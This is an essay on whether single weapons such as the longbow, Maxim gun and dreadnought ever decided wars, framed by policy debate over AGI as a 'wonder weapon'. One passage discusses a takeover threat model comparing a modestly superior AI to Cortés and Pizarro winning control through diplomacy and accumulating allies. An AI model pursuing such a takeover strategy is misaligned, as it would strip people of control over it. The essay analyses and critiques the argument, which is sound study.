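# Wonder weapons in history and why single technologies rarely decided wars

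## What it means for a weapon to decide a war

A wonder weapon is a new weapon that people expect to win a war largely by itself. The term comes from the German *Wunderwaffe*, which Nazi propagandists used for rockets, jet aircraft and other weapons introduced late in the Second World War. The hope is much older than the term. In *War and Technology* (2009), the historian Alex Roland describes inventors who thought they could abolish war by building a weapon so horrible that nobody would dare use it. Many new weapons changed how armies fought, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed who won, and historians have argued over it for decades.

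The term "wonder weapon" has lately come back in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, including research and engineering. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). He gave an example instead of a formal definition. It was a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's defences that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not hit back in kind. Cold War nuclear planners called a first strike splendid if it destroyed the other side's nuclear forces and so removed its second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. A wonder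 weapon in Mitre's sense appears suddenly, gives its first owner a large advantage, and decides the conflict before the opponent can respond.

Mitre's second problem sits awkwardly beside the first. Citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Mitre told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests it matters more to be able to adopt a technology than to be first to the breakthrough. If that holds for AGI too, a sudden lead in invention should not be worth so much. (It may not hold, since AGI would turn out inventions and is not itself a single one.)

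Governments may act on a belief in such a weapon even if the belief is false. Mitre urged officials to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, argue that an all-out race to AGI in the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger to the United States. The political scientist Alex Weisiger, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), thinks this advantage is smaller than people suppose. He bases this largely on how past wars went. The history therefore matters here, provided "decisive" is defined carefully.

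### Battles, campaigns and wars

Claims that a weapon "won" something tend to confuse engagements, campaigns and wars. An engagement is a single fight, a campaign is a linked series of engagements in one theatre, and a war is the whole contest, which usually ends when one side accepts terms. Weapons directly affect engagements, but the outcome of a campaign or war also depends on how many engagements there are, whether the winner can follow up its victories, and how much the loser will tolerate.

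Iraq in 2003 shows that success at one level can leave a war undecided at another. The American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks, but the Americans then had trouble securing the outcome they had fought for. Times Higher Education's *Big guns may win the battle but not the war* centres on this contrast. More firepower would probably not have helped, because, as Weisiger points out, a lack of military capacity was not what kept the United States from imposing its preferred form of government in Iraq or Afghanistan.

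Technical performance is an even worse guide than battlefield success. The strategist Colin Gray notes in *Weapons for Strategic Effect* (2001) that between 1910 and 1960 the striking range of warships grew from about 10 miles, for the guns of the battleship *Dreadnought*, to about 1,200 miles, for the Polaris missile. Yet Gray thought it hard to argue that navies had become much more powerful, because by 1960 land-based missiles and aircraft competed with ships, and the nuclear powers deterred one another. He judged weapons by their strategic effect, meaning what they contribute to the political purpose of the war.

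In the rest of this report, a technology is decisive if the war would probably have had a different winner without it. A weapon that only shortened a war by a year or halved its cost is not decisive, however much that mattered to the people involved.

### The counterfactual test

The definition implies that we can test a technology by asking who would have won without it if everything else had stayed the same. This test is harder to carry out than it sounds, as the English longbow shows.

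Edward I took more than 10,000 archers to Scotland in 1298, three for every mounted man-at-arms. English armies with large numbers of longbowmen later beat the Scots at Halidon Hill in 1333 and the French at Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt. Kelly DeVries, in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* (1997), wrote that most historians since at least the sixteenth century had believed the longbow changed English tactics, and that it had even received sole credit for many of the victories. DeVries challenged this view, but Clifford Rogers defended it in *The Efficacy of the English Longbow* (1998), arguing that the archers' power to strike down charging men was of decisive importance in battles from Halidon Hill to Verneuil in 1424. In *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt* (2015), DeVries still argued that in the original accounts the longbow and heavy armour play a part in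 the battle but do not determine its result.

It is hard to remove the longbow from Agincourt and keep everything else the same, because both armies had developed around the weapon. If Henry V's archers carry nothing, the test removes most of the English army and measures the value of several thousand men more than the value of a bow. If they carry crossbows or shorter bows, the result depends on how much better the longbow was, which is roughly what DeVries and Rogers disagree about. The French would also have fought differently. Most of their men-at-arms advanced on foot in heavy plate, probably in part because they had learned from earlier English archery not to ride. Without the longbow, they might well have attacked on horseback.

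The test is much easier to apply to the whole war. According to the encyclopaedia article *English longbow*, French horsemen caught the English archers at Patay in 1429 before they had prepared their ground, and routed them. By 1453 England had lost the Hundred Years' War. Since it lost even with the longbow, taking the weapon away could hardly have changed who won. Even if Rogers is right about every one of those battles, the longbow was not decisive in the sense used here, although it may have made the war much longer.

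A weapon did not win a war that its owner lost. It is harder to show that a weapon decided a war its owner won, because this requires showing that the margin of victory was narrow and that nothing else available could have made up the difference. There is seldom enough evidence to be sure of this.

### How an advantage disappears

Weapons lost their expected advantages in three main ways: countermeasures, imitation and operational limits. A countermeasure is a device, tactic or form of organisation that reduces a weapon's effect. In Ukraine, Weisiger notes, the growing importance of drones led both sides to invest in jamming equipment and plain netting. Imitation means the opponent gets the same weapon or an equivalent by copying, spying or inventing it independently. An operational limit is a constraint on use in the field: reliability, fuel, range, numbers, trained crews, or knowledge of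 where the targets are.

The war chariot may have met all of these. In Roland's account, it appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE and became dominant, and states either adopted it or dropped out of serious warfare. At Kadesh in 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and the Hittites sent an estimated 5,000 chariots against each other, and neither side won decisively. Within a century the chariot had lost its dominance, and nobody knows why. The historian William McNeill suspected that iron weapons had enabled foot soldiers to resist it. A change in infantry tactics could also explain the decline, and either would be a countermeasure. Or the race to buy chariots and horses may have bankrupted the states involved, which would make cost the operational limit.

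How much a new weapon affects a war depends on timing. Suppose that someone first demonstrates a working weapon at time *t*₀, that armed forces use it in numbers large enough to matter from *t*₁, and that the opponent has an effective countermeasure or an equivalent weapon at *t*₂. The lead time is *t*₁ − *t*₀, and the window of advantage is *t*₂ − *t*₁. For a weapon to decide a war against an opponent who can respond, its owner has to win within the window, or at least do damage that the opponent cannot repair afterwards. If the opponent is ready before *t*₁, there is no window. A long lead time can hurt the weapon's owner because it delays the weapon's use and gives the opponent longer to hear about it and prepare.

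Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes a similar window in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, where he calls the first-mover advantage in that field "significant but perishable". How significant the advantage is depends on how much the first mover can do before losing it.

### What historians make of technology

In military history, technological determinism is the view that weapons largely determine the outcome of a war, and that commanders, soldiers and governments have little influence on it. Few people call themselves determinists. In a 1990 article in the *Journal of Military History*, George Raudzens surveyed claims about "war-winning weapons" and treated the problem as one of measurement. That seems right, because anyone who writes that a weapon won a war has implicitly estimated how the war would have gone without it, but rarely states that estimate.

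In the 2007 FPRI essay *War and Technology*, the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld gave two reasons for doubting claims that a weapon decided a war. First, the enemy will sooner or later get hold of any weapon an army uses and copy it. Second, morale, cohesion and fighting power affect the result as well as equipment, and van Creveld thought that the longer a war lasts, the less likely technological superiority alone is to settle it. He also said that armies limit themselves by pursuing advanced weapons, which cost so much to develop that the US Congress kept cutting the number it bought. By his count, the United States had fought four major wars since 1945. It had drawn one, won one and lost one, and he expected it to lose the fourth, in Iraq, which was still going on.

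The American soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy reached a similar position by studying casualty rates. Shawn Woodford sets out the argument in the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*. Weapons have become steadily more lethal, yet average daily casualty rates in battle have fallen since 1600, with exceptions in the nineteenth century. Dupuy attributed the decline to changes in how soldiers fought. The decline is decent evidence that countermeasures work, but weaker evidence about who wins, because casualty rates can fall for both sides at once.

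Dupuy claims that working a weapon into doctrine, the agreed way a force fights with its equipment, mattered far more than inventing it. Dupuy found only six tactical systems in history in which weapons and tactics really fitted together and brought decisive results with few losses. One was the English system of Edward I, Edward III and Henry V, which Dupuy counted as a whole, with the longbow as one part of it.

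Van Creveld and Dupuy both made an exception for nuclear weapons. Van Creveld considered the bomb dropped on Hiroshima the first weapon against which there was no effective defence. Where both sides had the bomb, he argued, victory no longer ensured survival, and this stopped them from fighting large wars with each other. Dupuy thought the full significance of the exception was not yet clear. Neither view implies that the bomb would win a war between two powers that both had it.

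Roland gives technology a larger role than either, holding that it changes warfare more than anything else does and that Alexander the Great would be incompetent on a modern battlefield. But it still does not determine how a war turns out. In an image Roland borrows from the medievalist Lynn White, a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through. White argued that the stirrup made the heavy mounted knight possible but not inevitable. A later article, *Is military technology deterministic?* (Roland, 2020), concluded that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. That conclusion is a little too easy, because hardly anyone believes that a weapon guarantees victory. The interesting dispute is over how far it shifts the odds.

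Roland's own example of the chariot supports the case that the reaction against determinism has gone too far. If states that declined the chariot ceased to compete, adopting it was hardly a choice. Competition in war and trade can force a technology on everyone, whatever rulers prefer. Max Boot, the subject of The New York Sun's *The Difference Between Victory and Defeat*, writes that the right technology can give an army an edge that keeps its country dominant for centuries, although he also calls any such edge fragile. Walton's *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) describes the opposite danger, that military historians slip into deterministic explanations without noticing and that soldiers and politicians often regard technology as transformative.

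Some of this disagreement is about timescale. Over several centuries, competition makes it very likely that every surviving power will have chariots or gunpowder. In a single war between peers, meaning opponents with comparable industry, science and armed forces, both sides usually have such weapons already, so other factors decide the outcome. But an opponent that is not a peer and has no time to become one can lose to such a weapon in an afternoon.

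### The selection problem

A list of failed wonder weapons is easy to compile, but it proves less than it seems to. Dupuy defended the primacy of people over machines with eight cases in an essay first published in 1997 and reissued by the Dupuy Institute as *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018). He chose cases in which a force succeeded through the quality of its people against an enemy whose weapons were at least as sophisticated, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does. The first two cases are Germany against the Soviet Union and Germany against the West in the Second World War. Germany lost both, so its success must have been in the fighting rather than in the war.

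Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* has the same difficulty. It lists many countries that expected a quick victory, often because of new technology, and did not get one. Germany had its railways and industry in 1914, and the United States had helicopters and bombers in Vietnam. The commentary acknowledges that rapid victories "do sometimes happen" but does not count them.

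"Rarely" here means in a small share of all the weapons that people expected to win wars, including those that succeeded, and no one has an agreed list of those weapons. The successes are also hard to count. Historians may overlook a weapon that worked in a short, one-sided war because they attribute the result to the loser's weakness, or they may credit a weapon on the winning side with a victory that was due to numbers, money or luck.

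The nine cases that follow, from the Maxim gun to precision-guided munitions, therefore include wars that a gap in technology did decide, as well as weapons that disappointed. They can show under what conditions, and against which opponents, a technological lead lasted long enough to matter, though they are too few and too selectively chosen to estimate how often technology decides wars.

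## The Maxim gun and colonial conquest

A gap in weapons did decide some wars, and the best-known examples come from the European conquest of Africa at the end of the nineteenth century. The weapon most closely associated with that conquest is the Maxim gun, invented in 1884 by the American-born engineer Hiram Maxim. It was the first fully automatic machine gun, and it kept loading and firing for as long as the gunner pressed the trigger. The older Gatling gun had to be cranked by hand, and it was far more likely to jam, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman*.

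Maxim used the gun's recoil to reload it. When a cartridge fires, the bullet goes forward and the barrel recoils with equal momentum. The barrel can slide back a short distance, together with the bolt, the block that closes its rear end. A toggle, a jointed arm that lies straight like a locked knee, holds the two together until the bullet has left and the gas pressure has dropped. The recoiling parts then strike a fixed stop, which bends the toggle. The barrel halts and the bolt continues backwards, pulling out the empty case, drawing a fresh cartridge from a canvas belt and stretching a spring. The spring pulls the bolt forward with the new cartridge, the toggle straightens, and the gun fires again. A cycle takes about a tenth of a second, which gives 550 to 600 rounds a minute. The gun weighed about 27 kilograms, so a column could take several across country.

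### Shangani and Omdurman

The Maxim gun first played a large part in a battle on 25 October 1893, in what is now Zimbabwe. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company had sent about 700 armed police, with an unknown number of African auxiliaries, into the Ndebele kingdom. They had five Maxims, three other rapid-fire guns and two cannon. At about 2:15 a.m., 5,000 to 6,000 Ndebele attacked their camp by the Shangani river. The sentries raised the alarm in time, and the company's men fired from inside a laager, a defensive ring of wagons. Four of them died. The usual estimates are about 1,500 Ndebele dead at Shangani and about 2,500 more in a second attack a week later, at Bembezi. Both figures are probably rough, since they seem to come from the winning side.

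The Ndebele had modern rifles as well as spears. In 1888 Rhodes's agents had promised their king, Lobengula, a thousand Martini-Henry breech-loaders in partial payment for a mining concession. But one of the company's troopers thought the Ndebele shot very badly, and the rifles did them little good.

Two other fights against the Ndebele help to separate the Maxim's effect from that of the company's other advantages. In December 1893 the Ndebele surrounded a patrol that had rifles but no Maxims and killed 34 men, which suggests the Maxim mattered a great deal. But at Vegkop in 1836, about 40 Boer settlers with muzzle-loading muskets, fighting from a laager, had beaten off several thousand Ndebele and lost two men. The company would quite possibly have survived the night at Shangani without its Maxims, though probably with heavier losses.

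Omdurman, on 2 September 1898, was a much larger battle. Britain and Egypt were retaking Sudan from the Mahdist state, whose ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, had his capital across the Nile from Khartoum. A 23-year-old Winston Churchill rode with the British cavalry. Churchill, in *The River War*, gives the strength of the invading army, under Herbert Kitchener, as 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers. They had 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxims on land, and another 36 pieces and 24 Maxims on gunboats. The Khalifa had somewhere between 35,000 and 50,000 men, who according to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* fought mainly with spears, swords and outdated rifles. Kitchener lost 47 or 48 dead. Estimates of the Mahdist dead run from Churchill's 9,700 to about 12,000, which is more than 200 for each of Kitchener's. (Some of them were wounded men whom soldiers killed after the fighting,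 and this caused a scandal in Britain.)

Nobody knows how many of those deaths the Maxims caused. The artillery opened fire at about 2,750 metres and did terrible damage before the attackers came within range of the Maxims or rifles. Without his 44 Maxims, Kitchener would still have had 80 artillery pieces and the rifles of 24 infantry battalions. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* notes that the British battalions carried the Lee-Metford, a bolt-action magazine rifle.

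The battle was also closer in one place than the casualty totals suggest. Late in the morning the Khalifa's reserve attacked a mostly Sudanese brigade under Hector MacDonald, and a second force then attacked it from another side. MacDonald had eight Maxims and three artillery batteries. Even so, his soldiers were down to about three rounds each, and the nearest attackers were within 100 yards, when a British regiment arrived and drove them off. Churchill thought the brigade's position would have been "almost hopeless" if the two attacks had come together. Losing the brigade would not necessarily have lost the battle, let alone the war, but better timing by the Khalifa could have caused far more Anglo-Egyptian casualties.

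### What else the victories needed

Churchill credited the victory to transport, writing that "the Khalifa was conquered on the railway." The spending supports his view. The reconquest cost £E2.35 million (an Egyptian pound was worth slightly more than a British one), and £E1.18 million of that went on the railway, half the total and more than the £E1.0 million of ordinary military spending. The Nile has long stretches of rapids, so the army had to build lines around them, partly with untrained labourers who included released Mahdist prisoners. The railway also carried new gunboats south in sections.

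The army failed where its transport failed. After Omdurman the Khalifa escaped into Kordofan, a dry region to the south-west. The first expedition against him returned in February 1899 without a result, and camels died of thirst along the route. In October a force of some 7,000 men turned back because the Khalifa had withdrawn further into the desert. In November he came north again, and a smaller force under Reginald Wingate, with about 2,300 regulars and some 900 Arab riflemen, reached the wells before he did. It killed him and captured 3,000 of his fighting men, and lost three dead. The army had the same weapons as in October, but the Khalifa was now within reach.

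Local people did much of the fighting. More than two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese. About 2,500 irregulars from tribes that had turned against the Khalifa, many of them survivors of his rule, cleared the east bank of the Nile. Egypt also paid most of the cost, and Britain contributed the remaining £800,000, first as a loan and then as a gift.

The historian Daniel Headrick combined factors like these into a general account in a 1979 article, "The Tools of Imperialism". Some scholars had denied that technology made any difference to imperialism, and most argued about whether the motives were political or economic. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, Headrick accepted that motives mattered but wanted to explain how Europeans took so much land so quickly. Steamboats let them travel up rivers into the interior, but disease, especially malaria,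 killed more than half the Europeans on some early expeditions. Quinine made it possible to survive there. CCCOnline's *Technology* dates the discovery that daily doses prevent malaria to 1841, although the convincing demonstration probably came in 1854, when a British steamer went up the Niger and lost no Europeans to fever. Breech-loading rifles, and finally the Maxim, then allowed the small forces that reached the interior to defeat large armies.

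Each of these technologies removed an obstacle that had made the previous one less useful. If Headrick is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of the conquest was due to the Maxim, which arrived last and depended on a supply line that earlier inventions had made possible. Together, the technologies pass the test for a decisive technology, since it is very hard to see how Britain could have taken Sudan in the 1890s with muskets, sailing boats and no railway. The Maxim alone probably fails the test at Omdurman and is a close call at Shangani.

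### Why the gap stayed open

African armies sometimes found a countermeasure to European weapons. At Hafir in September 1896, Mahdist troops in trenches and riflemen in the tops of palm trees fought Kitchener's gunboats for two and a half hours. The gunboats could not silence them, and Kitchener had to send the boats past the position to threaten its line of retreat. Churchill thought that a few hundred riflemen and a few field guns could have closed the Nile to Kitchener in 1898 at Shabluka, where the river narrows to about 200 yards between cliffs. The Khalifa had built forts there but left them empty, and then attacked across an open plain in daylight. In Headrick's view, such attacks were a major reason for the defeats, and the groups that turned to guerrilla warfare were much harder to put down.

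The Khalifa also tried to mine the Nile with iron boilers full of gunpowder. The first one went off too early and destroyed the steamer that was laying it. The officer in charge of the second let water into the powder before he sank it, presumably for his own safety.

Copying the Maxim was harder still, because it needed precisely machined steel parts and a steady supply of identical brass cartridges, and a state without machine tools or a chemical industry could make neither in quantity. Churchill mentions rough lead balls and bits of telegraph wire among the bullets fired by the armies of such states. In West Africa, Samori Touré's smiths copied French repeating rifles by hand, which helped him hold out against France until 1898, but they never made enough.

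Buying weapons was the obvious alternative, and the European powers tried to prevent it. The Brussels Act, a treaty mainly against the slave trade, also restricted firearms. UK Parliament's *General Act of the Brussels Conference relative to the African Slave Trade* lists seventeen parties, including nearly every country that made modern guns, and shows that the treaty came into force on 31 August 1891. Its Article VIII, which The Gazette printed, banned most imports of firearms between 20° north and 22° south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. Shangani and Omdurman lie within this zone. Where a colonial power allowed exceptions, importers had to deposit the guns in controlled warehouses. In their 1899 agreement on Sudan, Britain and Egypt promised to pay special attention to enforcing these rules. In a later agreement, which FCDO (1908) reproduces, several powers suspended all arms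 sales to Africans in part of the continent for four years. This suggests that the first treaty had not worked well.

The Act alone cannot explain the gap, and probably did more to maintain it than to create it. Africans had bought hundreds of thousands of guns before 1890, most of them old models, and the Act had been in force for only two years when the Ndebele attacked at Shangani.

### Opponents with modern weapons

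If unequal access to weapons explains these victories, an African state that bought enough of them should have done much better, as Ethiopia did. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, the emperor Menelik II defeated an Italian army of roughly 15,000 to 18,000 men, many of them Eritrean soldiers, with 56 artillery pieces. Most estimates put Menelik's army at 80,000 to 120,000 men, the majority with firearms, and it also had some modern artillery. About 6,000 to 7,000 men died on the Italian side and perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 on the Ethiopian. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

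Churchill believed most of the Ethiopian weapons had come through French channels. Italy had also supplied some when it hoped to make Menelik a client ruler. Ethiopia lies inside the Brussels zone, but according to a study cited in Wikipedia's *Brussels Conference Act of 1890*, Menelik had managed to join the treaty. If so, Ethiopia could claim to import arms legally as a sovereign state.

The effect of the rifles at Adwa is hard to separate from that of serious Italian mistakes. The Italian columns lost touch with each other during a night march, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately with far greater numbers. But the Khalifa also had greater numbers and still lost. Ethiopia remained vulnerable because it had bought its arms and could not make the next generation. When Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, it took the country in seven months.

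The Boer War of 1899 to 1902 is a cleaner comparison, because Britain fought it right after the Sudan campaign and Kitchener eventually commanded there too. The Boers, descendants of mostly Dutch settlers, had two small republics and almost no arms industry, but one republic had enormous gold mines and used the money to buy German Mauser rifles, French and German artillery, and automatic cannon from Maxim's company. Both republics lay south of 22° south, outside the Brussels zone. In one week of December 1899, the British lost three battles, mostly to entrenched riflemen they could barely see.

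Britain won in the end, but it needed about 450,000 soldiers to defeat perhaps 60,000 to 90,000 Boers. It burned farms and held civilians in camps, where tens of thousands died. The war lasted more than two and a half years and cost Britain over £200 million, more than eighty times what the reconquest of Sudan had cost. Britain's advantage in money and men still decided the war, but the Boers had removed its advantage in weapons, which made conquest much harder.

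The Maxim gave no great power much of a lead over the others, because Maxim sold it to all of them. Germany's standard machine gun in 1914, the MG 08, was adapted from his design, and so was the British Vickers. Attackers on both sides in France and Belgium faced the kind of machine-gun fire that the Mahdists had faced at Omdurman, and the result was stalemate in the trenches.

### The conquistador precedent

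Europeans had a great military advantage in the late nineteenth century, but the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that they had no general superiority over Asian and African states before the late eighteenth century. In his account, they expanded with small and often private expeditions, depended on local allies, and usually deferred to strong rulers on land. Asian rulers often let Europeans dominate sea trade because territory mattered much more to them. This does not really contradict Headrick's main argument, which is about steamboats and breech-loaders, but it matters for anyone drawing lessons from earlier conquests.

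Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three sixteenth-century campaigns to argue that an AI only somewhat better than its rivals might be able to take control, even without overwhelming technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered an empire of several million people by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men, against opponents who sometimes had more cannon. Kokotajlo thinks technology was part of the explanation but that the lead was modest, and doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. The paper attributes the rest to strategic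 and diplomatic skill gained from experience of earlier conquests.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived and led to a civil war over the succession. Smallpox also devastated Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, before its fall. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso, and that it reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and made important allies. He also argued that the Spanish would have been hugely outnumbered even if 90% of the population had died. Barnett objected that a state that loses most of its people and its leaders may no longer be able to act as a state. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three history books.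 The limit seems right for Peru, where the civil war gave Pizarro his opportunity, but it is more debatable for Mexico.

Another problem is that Cortés had so many local allies that it is not obvious a small force conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo's figures for the final siege are about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Tlaxcalans and others were fighting an old enemy for their own reasons, and the Spanish left many local rulers in place for years afterwards. In his June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo includes such alliances in his theory, describing takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next fight. That is a plausible account of what happened, but it means the result depends on how divided the target already is.

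The claim that the technological lead was modest is weaker. Steel, horses and disciplined formations were old in Europe and Asia, but they were new to the Aztecs and Incas, who had little time to learn how to fight them. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, so not every item was a great advantage. Afonso's lead was smaller, except perhaps in ships and naval guns, and his conquests were correspondingly smaller. He took ports that a fleet could supply and defend, and left the large land empires alone. Even so, he failed to capture Aden in 1513, which would have given him control of the entrance to the Red Sea.

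## The dreadnought race

Few of the states that faced the Maxim gun could have made one, but Britain and Germany could each build whatever the other built. HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy completed in December 1906, outclassed every other battleship afloat and gave its name to all later ships of its kind. Germany had an equivalent less than three years later.

### What was new about the ship

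A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns in five twin turrets and no guns of intermediate size. Eight of the ten could fire to the same side, compared with four on older ships, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016).

The single calibre mattered because of how gunners found the range. At several miles they could not measure the distance well enough to hit at once, so they fired, watched where the shells splashed, and corrected their aim. Shells from guns of different sizes landed at different times and places, and observers could not easily tell the splashes apart, so the smaller guns could make it harder to hit with the big ones, as The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* points out. Eight equal guns could fire together, and if some shells fell short and others went over, the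 range was about right. The new battleship was also partly a response to the torpedo, a much cheaper weapon. Reginald Bacon, one of the officers behind the design, argued in a list reproduced by Weapons and Warfare that torpedoes forced fleets to fight further apart, and that at such distances only salvoes could find the range.

*Dreadnought*'s engines were also new. Older battleships had piston engines, which gave them 15 to 18 knots but risked breaking down if they ran at full speed for long. *Dreadnought* was the first battleship with steam turbines, in which steam spins bladed wheels, and it could sustain almost 21 knots. Speed mattered because a faster fleet could catch a slower one or avoid fighting it.

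Portsmouth Dockyard laid *Dreadnought*'s keel on 2 October 1905 and finished the ship in 14 months, when two years was normal. It saved time by prefabricating parts and using guns and turrets already made for other ships. The Admiralty gave the cost as £1.68 million. Later figures are higher. World War 1 Naval Combat's *Dreadnought Class Battleship* gives £1,785,683, and Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4* gives £1.85 million. The last older-style British battleships cost about £1.5 million each, so the navy got two and a half times as many heavy guns for perhaps a fifth more money.

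### How long the lead lasted

The idea of an all-big-gun battleship was public and international. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for one in 1903, as did an American naval officer, Homer Poundstone. Japan began the *Satsuma* in 1905 and planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but ran short of barrels and had to fit 10-inch guns in most of the positions. The United States began two all-big-gun battleships in December 1906 and completed them in early 1910.

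Germany's naval attaché in London reported the British plans early in 1905. By that autumn Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge of naval construction, had decided to match them. The first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service for trials in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*, according to dates the British government gave Parliament (Hansard, 1912). The real gap may have been slightly longer, because the British dates mark the end of trials and the German ones come before the final trials.

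However, a single ship could achieve little in those 34 months. The table shows how many dreadnoughts each side had in service, including battlecruisers, which had equally heavy guns but less armour, to make them faster.

| End of year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 |
| 1908 | 3 | 0 |
| 1909 | 7 | 2 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 9 |
| 1912 | 22–25 | 13–16 |
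| 1913 | 27 | 17 |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 |

The totals up to 1911 are based on dates in Hansard, and the 1914 figures come from 1914-1918-online. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* is the main source for the years between. It tends to list sister ships under the year the first was ready, so the 1912 totals are uncertain.

Britain could not repeat its record of building a dreadnought in 14 months, because it had no more spare turrets to use. The next three battleships took between 26 and 29 months. Britain had only one dreadnought until June 1908, and when it reached seven, in May 1909, Germany's first, *Nassau*, was five months from its trials. If the new type began to matter only when Britain had seven, Britain's advantage lasted about five months, and there was no war in that time.

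Britain kept its lead in numbers much longer than its lead in design. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that British ships took 24 months to build and German ones 36 to 40 (Hansard, 1911). Britain also spent more, raising its naval budget from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to £52.8 million in 1913–14. Some of the money went on improvements, and by 1914 *Dreadnought* itself was out of date. The *Orion* class, which entered service in 1912, had 13.5-inch guns, and *Queen Elizabeth*, planned that year, cost £4 million.

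Fear drove much of the spending. In early 1909 the Admiralty had reports that Germany was secretly ordering ships ahead of its published timetable. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, explains that the British expected to have 18 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. Germany was supposed to have 13, but might now have 17 or even 21. The public demanded eight new ships at once, and the government eventually ordered them. At the end of February 1912, Germany had nine in service and Britain had 15. The reports had some basis, since Germany had promised two ships to its shipyards months before officially ordering them. Krupp, which made the German navy's heavy guns, was also visibly expanding, and guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls. But the British had inferred Germany's plans from its capacity to build.

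### Whether Britain threw away its older fleet

In 1905 Britain had fifty modern first-class battleships. According to History of War's *British Battleship Classes of the First World War*, *Dreadnought* made them effectively obsolete. Critics at the time accused Admiral John Fisher, who headed the navy and led the push for the ship, of wiping out Britain's advantage. In 1904 Britain had led Germany by 30 to 10 in large battleships launched in the previous ten years, but both countries started from zero in the new type.

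Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, writes that the Victorian navy deliberately kept its designs conservative. If a rival came up with something good, British yards could copy it and have their version at sea first. John Brooks, in *Dreadnought* (2007), argues that Fisher should have kept to this policy. He thinks one more round of improved older ships would not have endangered Britain and would have delayed a race it did not want.

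The Americans and Japanese were about to build such ships anyway, which is the usual defence of Britain's decision not to wait. This does not fully answer Brooks, because the American ships took over three years to build, so Britain could have begun its own in 1907 and still finished first. But the Admiralty could not have known that in 1905, and waiting would have meant paying for more ships that it expected to be obsolete.

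Historians disagree about whether Fisher wanted battleships at all. Arthur Marder, whose work dominated the subject for decades, saw *Dreadnought* as an answer to Germany. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert later argued that Fisher was short of money and hoped to defend Britain with submarines and its trade with battlecruisers. Fisher had written in 1904, "what is the use of Battleships as we have hitherto known them? NONE!" Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, accepts much of their argument and treats the ship as a demonstration of new technology that succeeded too well. Seligmann, however, thinks the revisionists have badly underrated the German threat. Britain ordered 32 dreadnought battleships before the war, and by his account all of them were stationed facing Germany.

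The German plans are better evidence on whether Britain's older lead was worth keeping. In 1900, well before *Dreadnought*, Germany planned to raise its battle fleet from one-third of Britain's strength to two-thirds. In August 1914 it had 17 dreadnoughts to Britain's 29, or 59%. The new type made the race more expensive, but Germany ended up with a smaller fraction of Britain's strength than it had planned in 1900.

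### Tirpitz's risk theory

Tirpitz needed a fleet that could deter Britain, even if it could not beat the Royal Navy. In a February 1900 memorandum, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), his office admitted that Germany could not hope to strike at British trade because it lacked overseas bases and ships. Britain's other weakness was its lack of a large army at home. If the German fleet could threaten the British home fleet with destruction, Britain would not risk a war. Tirpitz expected this deterrent to bring political concessions too, because Britain would prefer to treat Germany as an equal.

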